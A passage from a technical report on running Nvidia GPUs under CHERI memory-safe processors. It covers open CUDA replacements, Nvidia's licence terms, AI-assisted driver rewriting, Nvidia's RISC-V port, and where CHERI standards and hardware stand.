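Nvidia's published modules made this much easier. xl0 uses Python versions of Nvidia's structures, which tinygrad generates automatically, and refers readers to a header in Nvidia's source tree for the request format. But the source comes with little explanation. xl0 does not know what the numbers in names like `NVOS21` mean, and the published code omits some of the control commands that CUDA programs use. tinygrad's developers probably had to learn some details by watching what `libcuda` does.

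mikex86's *LibreCUDA* is a second attempt. It also sends ioctls and fills the GPU's queues directly, but it aims to replace the functions that CUDA programs already call. It can load a compiled CUDA routine onto the GPU and launch it.

### What tinygrad still takes from Nvidia

tinygrad replaces `libcuda`, the CUDA runtime and cuBLAS, but not the GPU's firmware. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Tiny Corp successfully runs an Nvidia GPU on Arm MacBook through USB4* reported that tinygrad could drive an external Nvidia GPU from a Mac, which has no Nvidia kernel module to rely on. This works only with GPUs that have a GSP.

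The GSP firmware is probably one reason such a small company could do this. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* explains that the firmware now contains most of the hardware details that Nouveau's developers once had to reverse-engineer, and a driver only has to exchange messages with it.

tinygrad also needs a compiler for GPU code. tinygrad's *TinyGPU* tells Mac users to install Nvidia's closed `nvcc` through Docker, which runs Linux programs in a container. The earlier instructions that Tom's Hardware quotes use the open compiler from NVK instead.

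A closed compiler would be a small problem on a CHERI server because it doesn't have to run inside the application. The operator could run `nvcc` in a separate legacy process, or compile the GPU code on another machine and copy the result. A compiler bug could still produce faulty GPU code, but the compiler could not overwrite the application's memory.

Tinygrad generates its own GPU routines instead of using cuBLAS. It turns each calculation into a list of simple operations. It can then try many ways of arranging them and keep the fastest. The search takes time, but tinygrad saves the result for later runs.

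These generated routines seem to be slow. Sharma (2026), in *Nvidia RTX 5090 runs on macOS with new custom driver*, identifies them as the main bottleneck, ahead of the Thunderbolt cable between the Mac and the GPU. The external GPU produced the first word of a reply three to four times sooner than Apple's graphics system did, but that compares two different chips. tinygrad's documentation includes no comparison with CUDA on the same GPU, which an AI company would want to see first.

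### Compiling tinygrad for CHERI

Since tinygrad is mostly Python, much of it would need no recompilation. The Python interpreter would, and so would the C libraries it uses.

Its low-level code would need changes by hand, because Python programs often store addresses as integers. This simplified version of a step in xl0's notebook shows the problem:

```python
addr = libc.mmap(None, 0x10000, ...)       # a Python integer
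regs = ctypes.cast(addr, ctypes.c_void_p)  # a pointer made from it
```

On a CHERI machine, `regs` would have no valid tag, and the program would stop when it tried to write to the doorbell. The code would have to keep the original pointer object, but addresses in GPU memory could remain integers.

As with NVK, whoever did this could also widen the ioctl structures so that the program passed real capabilities to the kernel modules.

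An AI company would have to change more than the driver. Most of its models run in PyTorch or a similar framework, so it would have to rewrite them for tinygrad or connect PyTorch to tinygrad's runtime.

### NVK and matrix multiplication

NVK, the open Vulkan driver that X512 used on Haiku, can also run general calculations. Mesa lists it as fully conforming to Vulkan 1.4 on every Nvidia GPU since Maxwell, which came out in 2014. Because the developers have to get hardware and documentation from Nvidia, support for a new generation can arrive up to a year late, which is a long wait for AI companies that order new GPUs before they ship.

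Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for this. NVK gained basic support for them in 2025. Herbst (2025), in *Cooperative Matrix in NVK*, measured a small benchmark that does little besides multiply matrices. NVK's speed, compared with Nvidia's own driver, went up in stages:

| Version of NVK | Speed relative to Nvidia's driver |
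|---|---|
| First working version | 20% |
| Main version, September 2025 | up to 70% |
| Development branch, September 2025 | up to 92% |

Two fixes had the largest effects. NVK had configured the GPU's shared memory so that only one group of threads could run where two would fit, and correcting this doubled the speed. It had also made threads wait until their writes were visible to the whole GPU, when the writes only had to be visible to their own group. Limiting the wait to the group added another 50%.

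An operator would need about 43% more GPUs to do the same work in the same time at 70% of Nvidia's speed, or about 9% more at 92%. Even 9% more GPUs could cost far more than porting a driver to CHERI.

Running a whole model is harder than this benchmark. In July 2025, airlied, who works on NVK, ran an 8-billion-parameter language model on several GPUs and found NVK "a fair way behind" Nvidia's software (*ramalama/mesa*, 2025). airlied thinks better compiler optimisation and support for a newer set of matrix instructions can close most of the gap. NVK has probably improved since then.

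Open software can also run some closed GPU code. James (2026), in *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support*, reports that NVK can load the CUDA binaries for DLSS, Nvidia's image-upscaling feature, if they include a version for the user's GPU. In principle, an open library could do the same with the compiled GPU routines in cuBLAS, and replace only the host code that selects and launches them.

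### Training on many GPUs

A large model needs software that moves data among GPUs, and here the open replacements are furthest behind.

During training, each GPU often works on different examples and calculates its own corrections to the model. The GPUs must then add their corrections together. A common method passes pieces of the data around a ring. With *N* GPUs and *S* bytes of corrections on each, every GPU sends:

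```text
2 × (N − 1) / N × S
```

For 8 GPUs and 16 GB of corrections, each GPU sends 28 GB. This takes about a second over a PCIe connection at 28 GB a second, and about 0.06 seconds over NVLink on an H100, at up to 450 GB a second in each direction. A training run may repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times, so a CUDA replacement that could not use NVLink would be of little use for serious training.

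NCCL currently handles communication between GPUs. It picks a route for each pair, such as NVLink, PCIe, or RDMA to another server, then runs routines on the GPUs that send and add the data. tinygrad can copy buffers between GPUs through its queues, but its runtime documentation describes nothing comparable to NCCL's choice of routes across a cluster. Vulkan, the interface that NVK implements, has no equivalent of NCCL.

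The best option might be to keep NCCL and replace the CUDA runtime and `libcuda` beneath it. A project like LibreCUDA would have to supply the functions that NCCL calls, including those that share GPU memory between processes and make it available to a network card. Nvidia's published modules already contain the kernel half of this.

Tinygrad or NVK may already be good enough for one person running a model on one GPU. Serving a large model on eight GPUs would take much more work, and training one on thousands would require a communication library that nobody has yet shown running without CUDA.

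### The comparison with AMD

AMD has published most of the software that Nvidia keeps closed. Its counterpart to CUDA, ROCm, first came out in 2016:

| Job | Nvidia | Open substitute for Nvidia GPUs | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Published modules | Nouveau; Nova, at an early stage | `amdgpu`, open and part of Linux |
| User-space driver | `libcuda`, closed | tinygrad's NV runtime; NVK | ROCm's runtime, open |
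| Compiler for GPU code | Closed | NVK's compiler | Based on LLVM, open |
| Linear algebra | cuBLAS, closed | tinygrad's generated routines | rocBLAS, open |
| Communication among GPUs | NCCL, open but needs CUDA | Simple copies in tinygrad | RCCL, open and derived from NCCL |
| GPU firmware | Closed | None | Closed |

AMD's firmware also does less of the driver's work than Nvidia's, but scheduling is one of its jobs. As the Linux kernel documentation explains, programs can create more queues than the GPU has slots for, and the firmware swaps queues in and out according to their priority and how long they have run. The open kernel driver keeps a record of each queue's state for the firmware to load. Replacing the host software doesn't avoid this closed firmware. pythoninthegrass's *TinyGPU Setup on macOS* notes that tinygrad downloads it the first time someone uses an AMD GPU.

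Anyone could recompile all of ROCm's main host software for CHERI without asking AMD. There is probably no working port, because Morello's Mali is still the only GPU that works on a CHERI system. Somebody may have compiled parts of ROCm for CHERI without announcing it.

If closed code were the main reason that GPU servers don't use CHERI, AMD's GPUs should have been the first to get there. After ten years of mostly open source, they haven't, so something else must be stopping both companies' GPUs at present. Several explanations are plausible:

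- **There is no suitable processor.** AMD builds ROCm mainly for x86 servers, and CHERI for x86 is only a sketch.
- **The kernel driver depends on Linux.** That makes it hard to move to CheriBSD, and pure-capability Linux is less mature than CheriBSD.
- **The code is hard for outsiders to work on.** airlied complains about GPU software from all three large vendors, including "over the wall" releases and open code that nobody outside the vendor could realistically support or fix.
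- **Few people want it yet.** Most AI companies that worry about theft of model weights use Nvidia GPUs, and the barrier surveys found little commercial demand for CHERI of any kind.

The shortage of processors looks like the most important of these. On Morello, CHERI researchers had a GPU and an open driver for it, and used both.

Opening the source cannot make a visible difference until someone builds a CHERI processor for servers, so the AMD comparison doesn't show that closed code is harmless. If developers then port ROCm within a year or two while CUDA users wait for Nvidia, closed code will have become the main obstacle for Nvidia's customers.

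There is also some evidence from AMD hardware on whether outsiders can match a vendor's software. In airlied's test on a Radeon RX 7900 XT, Mesa's open Vulkan driver for AMD GPUs generated text faster than ROCm but took longer to process the prompt. Both programs are open, so the test provides little evidence about reverse engineering, but it suggests that a general graphics driver can come close to specialised AI software on one GPU.

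### What Nvidia's licence allows

The current terms are in NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) for CUDA 13.3, which covers the display driver as well as the CUDA toolkit. Four of its rules matter here:

| Clause | Rule | Likely effect on a CHERI project |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2(1) | Users may not reverse-engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of the software | Rules out rebuilding `libcuda` from its binary |
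| 1.2(2) | Users may not modify it or make derivative works, except where the licence allows | Rules out editing the binary to use capabilities |
| 1.2(8) | Users may not reverse-engineer CUDA's output to translate it for a "non-NVIDIA platform" | Probably none, if the code still runs on an Nvidia GPU |
| 2.1 | Users may develop applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs | None |

People who say that Nvidia bans translation layers usually mean clause 1.2(8). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*, the clause first appeared in the files installed with CUDA 11.6. Its likely targets were ZLUDA, a project for running CUDA programs on other companies' GPUs, and some Chinese chip makers. Any argument by Nvidia that a CHERI server is a different platform looks weak, because the server would change the host processor but keep the Nvidia GPU.

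tinygrad's approach carries less legal risk than decompiling. The published modules have an MIT licence, and Nvidia's agreement gives way to a component's own licence where the two conflict. Developers can therefore read and copy the structure definitions freely. It is less clear whether logging the commands that a running `libcuda` sends counts as reverse engineering.

The law can also override a licence. In the European Union, people with a right to use a program may decompile it when this is necessary to make other software work with it, and a contract cannot take that right away. The exception covers only the parts needed for compatibility, so it might protect someone writing a replacement for `libcuda` but not someone copying the whole library. US courts have treated some reverse engineering for compatibility as fair use, but they have also enforced contracts that prohibit it. A large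 AI company that depends on Nvidia for its GPUs would probably avoid the question, because Nvidia can end the licence immediately if a user violates its intellectual property rights or joins any legal proceeding against it over the software.

The terms are less restrictive about running the binaries unmodified. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025), for CUDA 13.0, lets people redistribute the parts made for Linux, FreeBSD, or systems derived from their source code, if the object code is unchanged. CheriBSD derives from FreeBSD, so its developers could probably package CUDA for use in legacy processes.

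### Rebuilding closed code with AI

Reverse engineering used to take volunteers years, as it did for Nouveau and Lima. In 2026 AI began to do much of this work, and some of the first cases involve GPU drivers.

The closest case is nvdriver, the experimental replacement for `nvidia.ko`. SecurityDog (2026) reports in *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* that Eric Hartford worked from Nvidia's driver release 580.178.04. nvdriver runs at practically the same speed as Nvidia's driver unless it raises the V100's memory clock. Matching Nvidia's speed is easier than it sounds, because CUDA programs launch their work without entering the kernel.

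It is uncertain how widely nvdriver works. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You*, by a reviewer who read the code, calls it a real project but says only V100 cards are verified. According to SecurityDog, the project's page also lists tests on three newer cards. The first release was on 29 November 2026, so the software has had very little use.

In March 2026 Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice-president for AI software, had Claude Code write a user-space driver in Python, inspired by tinygrad's. *AMD VP Used Claude Code to Build a Pure-Python GPU Driver* describes how the driver bypasses ROCm and communicates directly with the kernel driver. It can load programs, manage memory and queues, and use several GPUs. It passed 130 tests and ran on the MI300X, one of AMD's data-centre GPUs. Elangovan never opened a code editor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon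 Linux userland driver in Python*.

This shows how quickly AI can write a basic replacement for a library like `libcuda` when the interface underneath is open. But the driver is meant for testing and debugging, and isn't meant to match ROCm's speed or range of features.

msuiche's *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* gives an idea of the pace, though it doesn't involve GPUs. It describes a Rust kernel with the same general structure as Windows. Claude Fable 5 took the kernel's core from nothing to booting in an emulator in 38 minutes, as part of a project that lasted a few weeks. The kernel passed all its own tests, but that is much easier than running existing Windows drivers.

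None of these projects rebuilt `libcuda`, cuBLAS or the CUDA compiler, so they are only indirect evidence of what AI could do for CUDA. An AI agent could decompile `libcuda` into C, work out which values are pointers, and compile the result for CHERI. Alternatively, it could write a new library from Nvidia's public headers and the published modules, as tinygrad's developers did by hand. Decompiling would probably copy more of the library's behaviour, but it conflicts directly with clause 1.2(1).

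Either way, the agent would need to check its work. It could do this with Yan and colleagues' tool, which captures the commands that `libcuda` sends to the GPU. The agent could run the same program with the original library and the new one, then compare the two sets of commands, allowing for differences in memory addresses. A pure-capability build would also help expose buffer overflows in the new library during these tests.

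Some of the work would still be expensive. Fast matrix routines need careful tuning for each GPU, though AI can probably do much of that too. Testing a communication library requires a cluster of GPUs. The agent would also have to repeat its checks for every Nvidia release. And a company would be trusting its model weights to a driver that Nvidia doesn't support and that few people have reviewed.

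AI makes porting open code less work as well, so effort is becoming a weaker explanation for the lack of a CHERI version of ROCm. Nvidia would save the most work, because its engineers could give the same AI agents the source code of `libcuda` and the company's own test suites without licence restrictions.

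## Nvidia's own port of CUDA to RISC-V

Only Nvidia can compile CUDA for a new kind of processor, and it is now doing so for RISC-V, the instruction set that most current CHERI work targets. The port is for ordinary RISC-V processors, without capabilities. Nvidia has explained why it waited and what it needs from the hardware, which gives a fair idea of what it would want before supporting CHERI.

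### From first idea to a working server

Nvidia considered a RISC-V port in 2022 but did not announce one until July 2025. In RISC-V International's *NVIDIA on RVA23* (2025), an interview from the following month, Nvidia vice-president Frans Sijstermans said the company "wouldn't have considered this without RVA23". RVA23 is a fixed list of features that a RISC-V processor must have to run general-purpose software. The other standards that Nvidia wanted arrived over the next 19 months, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library*:

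| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Nvidia considers porting CUDA to RISC-V |
| October 2024 | RISC-V International ratifies RVA23 |
| February 2025 | It ratifies a standard for server chips |
| July 2025 | Nvidia announces the port at a conference in China |
| August 2025 | RISC-V International ratifies a standard for starting up a machine and describing its hardware |
| May 2026 | It ratifies a standard for whole server platforms |
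| August 2026 | Nvidia explains its requirements at the Hot Chips conference, and CUDA runs on a RISC-V server |

Nvidia gave no release date in 2025. It said the port depended on data-centre RISC-V processors becoming available, according to RISC-V International's *Nvidia to bring CUDA platform support to the RISC-V* (2025).

The first suitable machine came from SiFive (2026), a company that designs RISC-V processors. Its BigSky server has 32 cores, 256 GB of memory and 64 lanes of fast PCIe, and can hold a full-size GPU, according to SiFive's product page. SiFive runs CUDA on BigSky and uses the server to control Nvidia GPUs that run language models. BigSky is a development machine that SiFive makes in limited quantities. SiFive said its work with Nvidia is continuing but did not say when other customers could download CUDA for RISC-V.

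### What Nvidia needs from a host processor

RISC-V consists of a small base instruction set and many optional extensions. If every chip maker chose different extensions, Nvidia would have to ship several versions of `libcuda` or use only the features that all the chips shared. The RVA23 profile makes a set of extensions mandatory, including vector arithmetic and support for virtual machines, so one binary can run on any chip that complies. This matters more for closed software than for open software, because users can recompile open software for their own chips.

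A server also needs a standard way to start up and to give the operating system a description of its hardware. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists ACPI as one of Nvidia's examples. ACPI is a set of tables containing that description, and it gained RISC-V support only in May 2025. Without such standards, Nvidia might need to adapt its driver to each manufacturer's way of handling interrupts or finding PCIe devices.

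Two further requirements are specific to CUDA. One is *coherent* PCIe. When a GPU finishes a job, it writes a value to host memory, but the processor may still have an old copy of that value in its cache. Coherent hardware automatically prevents the processor from using the old copy. Without it, the driver would have to clear the right part of the cache each time, which is slow and easy to get wrong. Nvidia thinks most, and perhaps all, modern server processors already have this feature.

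The other is direct transfer between GPUs. Suppose one GPU has 8 GB of results that another needs. If the host processor can route PCIe traffic between its own slots, the data makes a single trip. If it can't, the first GPU has to write the 8 GB to host memory and the second has to read it from there, for a total of 16 GB of PCIe traffic.

Nvidia's largest systems connect the processor and GPU through NVLink instead of PCIe. Chip makers that want their processors used in these systems through Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme must meet all the requirements above and add an interface with roughly the capacity of 88 PCIe lanes. They also need Nvidia's networking software and NCCL to work on those processors. SiFive is the programme's RISC-V partner.

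NVLink would create an extra problem for a CHERI processor. It lets the processor and GPU access all of each other's memory coherently, so the GPU may keep host data in its caches, which cannot store CHERI's tags. The processor's end of the link would have to clear the tag of any capability that the GPU might have changed. No CHERI chip has been connected to a GPU over NVLink.

Finally, Sijstermans asked manufacturers for physical boards with PCIe slots as soon as possible, even early versions. He said that developing on virtual hardware added a lot of work.

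### Why Nvidia agreed

Sijstermans said that Nvidia sells accelerated computing, so if a server manufacturer chooses RISC-V, Nvidia wants its GPUs to work there too. He also expected RISC-V to bring CUDA to new markets, because companies can design small processors for particular jobs. The interview mentions export controls as another reason for CUDA not to depend on one architecture or licensing system.

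Nvidia would have less commercial reason to make a CHERI version. The ordinary port can win new customers because companies with ordinary RISC-V servers cannot use CUDA without it. A company with a CHERI server could probably run that port as a legacy binary and would buy the same GPUs either way. Nvidia would earn more from a CHERI version only if some customers refused to buy GPUs without it or would pay extra for it.

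Neither the interview nor ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk mentions CHERI, and Nvidia does not seem to have announced whether it will support it.

### Arm and POWER

Nvidia has added and dropped host processors before. In June 2019 it announced that it would bring its full set of AI and supercomputing software to Arm servers, mainly so customers could build more energy-efficient supercomputers. Nvidia had supported Arm mostly on its own small Jetson boards until CUDA 11 brought full support in 2020.

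Arm already had a server standard, the Server Base System Architecture (SBSA), and Nvidia still uses those initials in the name of its Arm server download. Several manufacturers were also selling suitable processors. Nvidia later made Arm central to its business by designing the Grace processor, announced in 2021.

While Nvidia is porting CUDA to RISC-V, it appears to have dropped support for IBM's POWER processors after CUDA 12.4, released in early 2024. IBM began selling POWER servers with Nvidia GPUs in 2014 and later built NVLink into the processors. Summit, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018, combined POWER9 processors with Nvidia GPUs.

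CUDA worked well on POWER, but support ended, probably because there were no new machines that needed it. IBM left NVLink out of POWER10 in 2021 and did not make a successor to its POWER9 GPU servers. The US laboratories that had bought the POWER machines chose AMD processors and GPUs for their next flagship systems.

Nvidia would therefore commit to a CHERI version only if it expected a steady supply of CHERI servers. A single government-funded machine might persuade Nvidia to produce a version, but probably not to maintain it for ten years.

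### The CHERI standard for RISC-V

RISC-V International is turning CHERI into an official standard called RVY. Its *CHERI Ratification Plan* set the design freeze for June 2025 and ratification for that August, but the organization missed both dates. CHERI is not in the library of ratified standards, which includes entries up to June 2026.

The draft from RISC-V International (2024) carries the label "Stable", which means that anything could still change but large changes are unlikely. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* describes the remaining steps:

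1. RISC-V's members review the stable draft for two weeks.
2. The organisation freezes the design, and its architecture committee decides whether it is complete.
3. The public has 30 days to comment.
4. The technical steering committee and then the board approve it.

These steps could take only a few months if nobody finds a serious problem. In November 2025, *Progress of CHERI* (Watson, 2025) described the specification as close to ratification. But in October the architecture committee was still discussing the base instruction set and even its name, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*.

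RVY defines how capabilities work, but ratifying it would not give Nvidia the equivalent of RVA23. A separate profile, provisionally called RVYA, will list the extensions that a CHERI application processor should have. Andy Moore (2026) of RISC-V International listed the CHERI profiles as still in progress in spring 2026.

RVA23 requires some of the missing pieces. The CHERI versions of RISC-V's virtual machine support and *pointer masking*, which lets software keep extra data in the unused upper bits of an address, are both experimental. Developers have not fully prototyped them, and according to the draft, they are not ready to be ratified. A company could build a CHERI chip without them, but Nvidia might not accept it as a complete server processor. The chip also couldn't use the virtual machine arrangement for isolating Nvidia's software.

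SiFive announced that CUDA was running on ordinary RISC-V 22 months after RVA23 was ratified. A CHERI version would probably take longer once a CHERI profile is ready, because SiFive already had a suitable server core when RVA23 came out.

### CHERI processors that could host a GPU

No company has announced a CHERI processor in BigSky's class.

| Processor | Type | Latest known position | Could it host a data-centre GPU? |
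|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's Morello | Four-core, 64-bit Arm | Research boards in limited numbers | Possibly, for experiments |
| Codasip's X730 | 64-bit RISC-V design that other companies can license | Four cores running on programmable chips | Only if a company builds a server chip around it |
| CHERI-Toooba and CVA6-CHERI | 64-bit RISC-V designs | Running on programmable chips | No |
| lowRISC's CHERI Mocha | Open-source design for part of a chip | Presented in March 2026 | No |
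| SCI Semiconductor's ICENI | Microcontrollers | First chips came back from the factory in late 2025 | No |

Morello is the only CHERI system that a researcher could realistically try with an Nvidia card today, and it would use the Arm version of CUDA. *Progress of the Alliance* (Eftimakis, 2025) reports that the CHERI Alliance had some boards left in November 2025. However, Arm has not announced a commercial version of Morello, so making CUDA work on it would not create a market.

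The X730 is the most plausible starting point for a product. Shaw (2026), in *CHERI performance*, benchmarked a four-core version, but on programmable chips, which are far slower than finished silicon. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) presents lowRISC's design as a way to lower the cost and risk of adopting CHERI. A chip maker would still have to supply fast cores, PCIe and everything else in a server.

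The ICENI chips are much closer to commercial use, but they are for embedded devices. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) compares the range of cores in this family to Arm's microcontrollers and says that SCI planned mass production for 2026. Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, describes the company as developing processors as well as microcontrollers, but none of this suggests a server chip soon.

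### Asking Nvidia to support the ordinary version on CHERI

The simplest request to Nvidia is for permission to run CUDA's ordinary RISC-V version on a CHERI server as a legacy binary. Nvidia would have to release the RISC-V port, support the CHERI server and investigate faults that customers report, but it would not have to compile anything new.

CUDA is not tied to particular chips, according to the Sijstermans interview, and Nvidia releases it for platforms that meet a defined profile. If a CHERI processor met the RVA23 profile when running ordinary code, Nvidia would have little technical reason to refuse to release CUDA for it.

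Running legacy binaries also depends on the chip designer, because RVY supports them only through an optional extension called Zyhybrid. A maker of embedded chips may leave Zyhybrid out to keep the design simple, since its customers recompile everything anyway. Nvidia's ordinary binaries would not run on a server without Zyhybrid, and because the code is closed, the customer could not use CUDA until Nvidia produced a new version.

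A CHERI kernel needs modified kernel modules, and Nvidia may also refuse to support a system whose driver somebody else has changed. It could avoid this problem by accepting the changes into its own published source, where they would not affect other machines. The main work would then be testing, which might need only one CHERI server in Nvidia's laboratory at first.

Nvidia could agree to all this cheaply, but memory errors in `libcuda` would remain as dangerous as before.

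### Asking for a pure-capability version

The more ambitious request is for Nvidia to compile its host libraries as pure-capability code and ship them as a second product. The libraries could stay closed, but Nvidia would have to deal with compilers, a different pointer size, and testing.

#### Compilers

The main CHERI compiler is a modified version of LLVM, the open-source compiler framework. In *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, Anderson, Clarke and colleagues proposed adding CHERI to the standard version, which they estimated would take about 40,000 lines of code. Other LLVM developers mostly welcomed the plan. At the time, the main CHERI version was based on LLVM 17, several releases behind, and existing CHERI processors used an older set of instructions than RVY. In January 2026, Richardson (2026) submitted the patch *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)*.

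Some features were missing. For example, no CHERI processor supported *linker relaxation*, in which the linker replaces long instruction sequences with shorter ones once it knows where everything is in memory. Its absence would make programs somewhat larger and perhaps slower, but would not stop Nvidia from building CUDA.

GCC support is a bigger gap, because GCC is the standard compiler on most Linux systems and `nvcc` normally uses it to compile a CUDA program's host code. RISC-V International's early plan for the standard relied on LLVM and included no GCC support, so Nvidia and its customers would have to use LLVM's Clang compiler for pure-capability code. The plan also left any additions to the RISC-V ABI for later, and Nvidia could not promise lasting compatibility until those rules were final.

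#### Pointers of two sizes

Nvidia could recompile every library on the host and still have a problem with pointers, because CUDA programs share data structures with the GPU. This one contains two addresses in GPU memory:

```c
struct job {
    float *in;     /* GPU: bytes 0-7.   CHERI host: bytes 0-15  */
    float *out;    /* GPU: bytes 8-15.  CHERI host: bytes 16-31 */
};
```

In pure-capability code, the host's version is 32 bytes long and the GPU's is still 16. The GPU would therefore misread the second pointer, just as a legacy `libcuda` would misread PyTorch's array of arguments.

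This would affect real AI software. PyTorch passes small arrays of pointers to the GPU for many simple operations, such as adding two sets of numbers. Nvidia would have at least three ways to deal with it:

- **Widen pointers on the GPU.** The layouts would match again, but Nvidia would have to change its GPU compiler and recompile the routines in cuBLAS and its other libraries. The GPU would also waste memory on bounds that it does not check.
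- **Add a separate type for GPU addresses.** It would stay at 8 bytes on both sides. CUDA's lower-level interface already represents GPU addresses as 64-bit integers, but most programs use ordinary pointers and would need editing.
- **Convert the structures automatically.** `nvcc` knows the types of a routine's arguments and could rearrange them at each launch. This would work for arguments but not for pointers inside a larger block of data that the program copies to the GPU.

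Shared memory is the hardest case because CUDA lets a program build a data structure such as a linked list on the host and have the GPU follow the same pointers. None of these changes would let the GPU write a pointer with a valid tag, so Nvidia might have to exclude such programs from the first version. Most neural networks would be unaffected, because they mainly share large arrays of numbers.

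The requests to the kernel modules would be easier to fix, because Nvidia could widen the pointer fields on both sides in the same release.

#### Testing and support

Developers can start work without a CHERI chip. CHERI Alliance's *Towards a reference QEMU for CHERI platform emulation* (2026) describes an emulator for Morello and a recent draft of the RISC-V standard. The emulator would let Nvidia find lost tags in code that does not need a GPU. But any serious test of `libcuda` needs a physical GPU and a CHERI processor that can host it, so if virtual hardware was a burden for the ordinary RISC-V port, it would be a bigger one for a CHERI port.

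Nvidia would then have to repeat the tests for each release, GPU generation and supported version of Linux. Its customers would need pure-capability versions of Python, PyTorch and all the compiled packages that their programs load. If few customers switched, Nvidia would be maintaining a separate product for a handful of users, as it was by the end of its support for POWER.

### Who could create the demand

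The UK government has been CHERI's main public sponsor in recent years. *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts funding so far at more than £80 million of public money and £200 million from industry. In it, the department also offers up to £3 million to companies developing CHERI chips and up to £1.5 million for a programme to find the first customers.

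These sums are too small to produce a server processor. RSM UK's estimate for a high-end Arm design comes to £30 million to £45 million, assuming £150,000 per engineer-year and excluding manufacturing. By comparison, SiFive raised $400 million in its latest funding round to speed up its data-centre products.

Governments could do more as customers. If several of them required memory-safe host processors for AI systems that handle secrets, chip makers and Nvidia would have a market to build for. Governments could accept legacy CUDA libraries in an isolated process at first and tighten the rule later, because they would have nothing to buy if they demanded pure-capability CUDA from the start.

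Cloud companies are better placed to get the hardware built because they order processors in large numbers, and some design their own. SiFive says that large cloud companies are already running workloads on BigSky, so one of them could ask for a CHERI version of a similar core. Google is the most likely candidate. Its engineer Alexander Richardson chairs RISC-V International's CHERI interest group and sits on the governing board of the CHERI Alliance (2026). Google also has its own AI chips, TPUs, so it could recompile much of their host software for CHERI without asking Nvidia.

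AI laboratories have the strongest reason to protect model weights, and the largest of them spend billions of dollars on Nvidia GPUs. Google is the only one with a representative on the Alliance's board, which includes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the telecoms company BT. A laboratory could make CHERI support a condition of a large order, but its dependence on Nvidia's products would weaken its bargaining position, and a promise of pure-capability CUDA would be of little use before there is a server to run it on. Ordering a CHERI server processor with Zyhybrid from a chip maker would be more useful at this stage, because the laboratory could run ordinary CUDA on it while pressing Nvidia for a pure-capability version.
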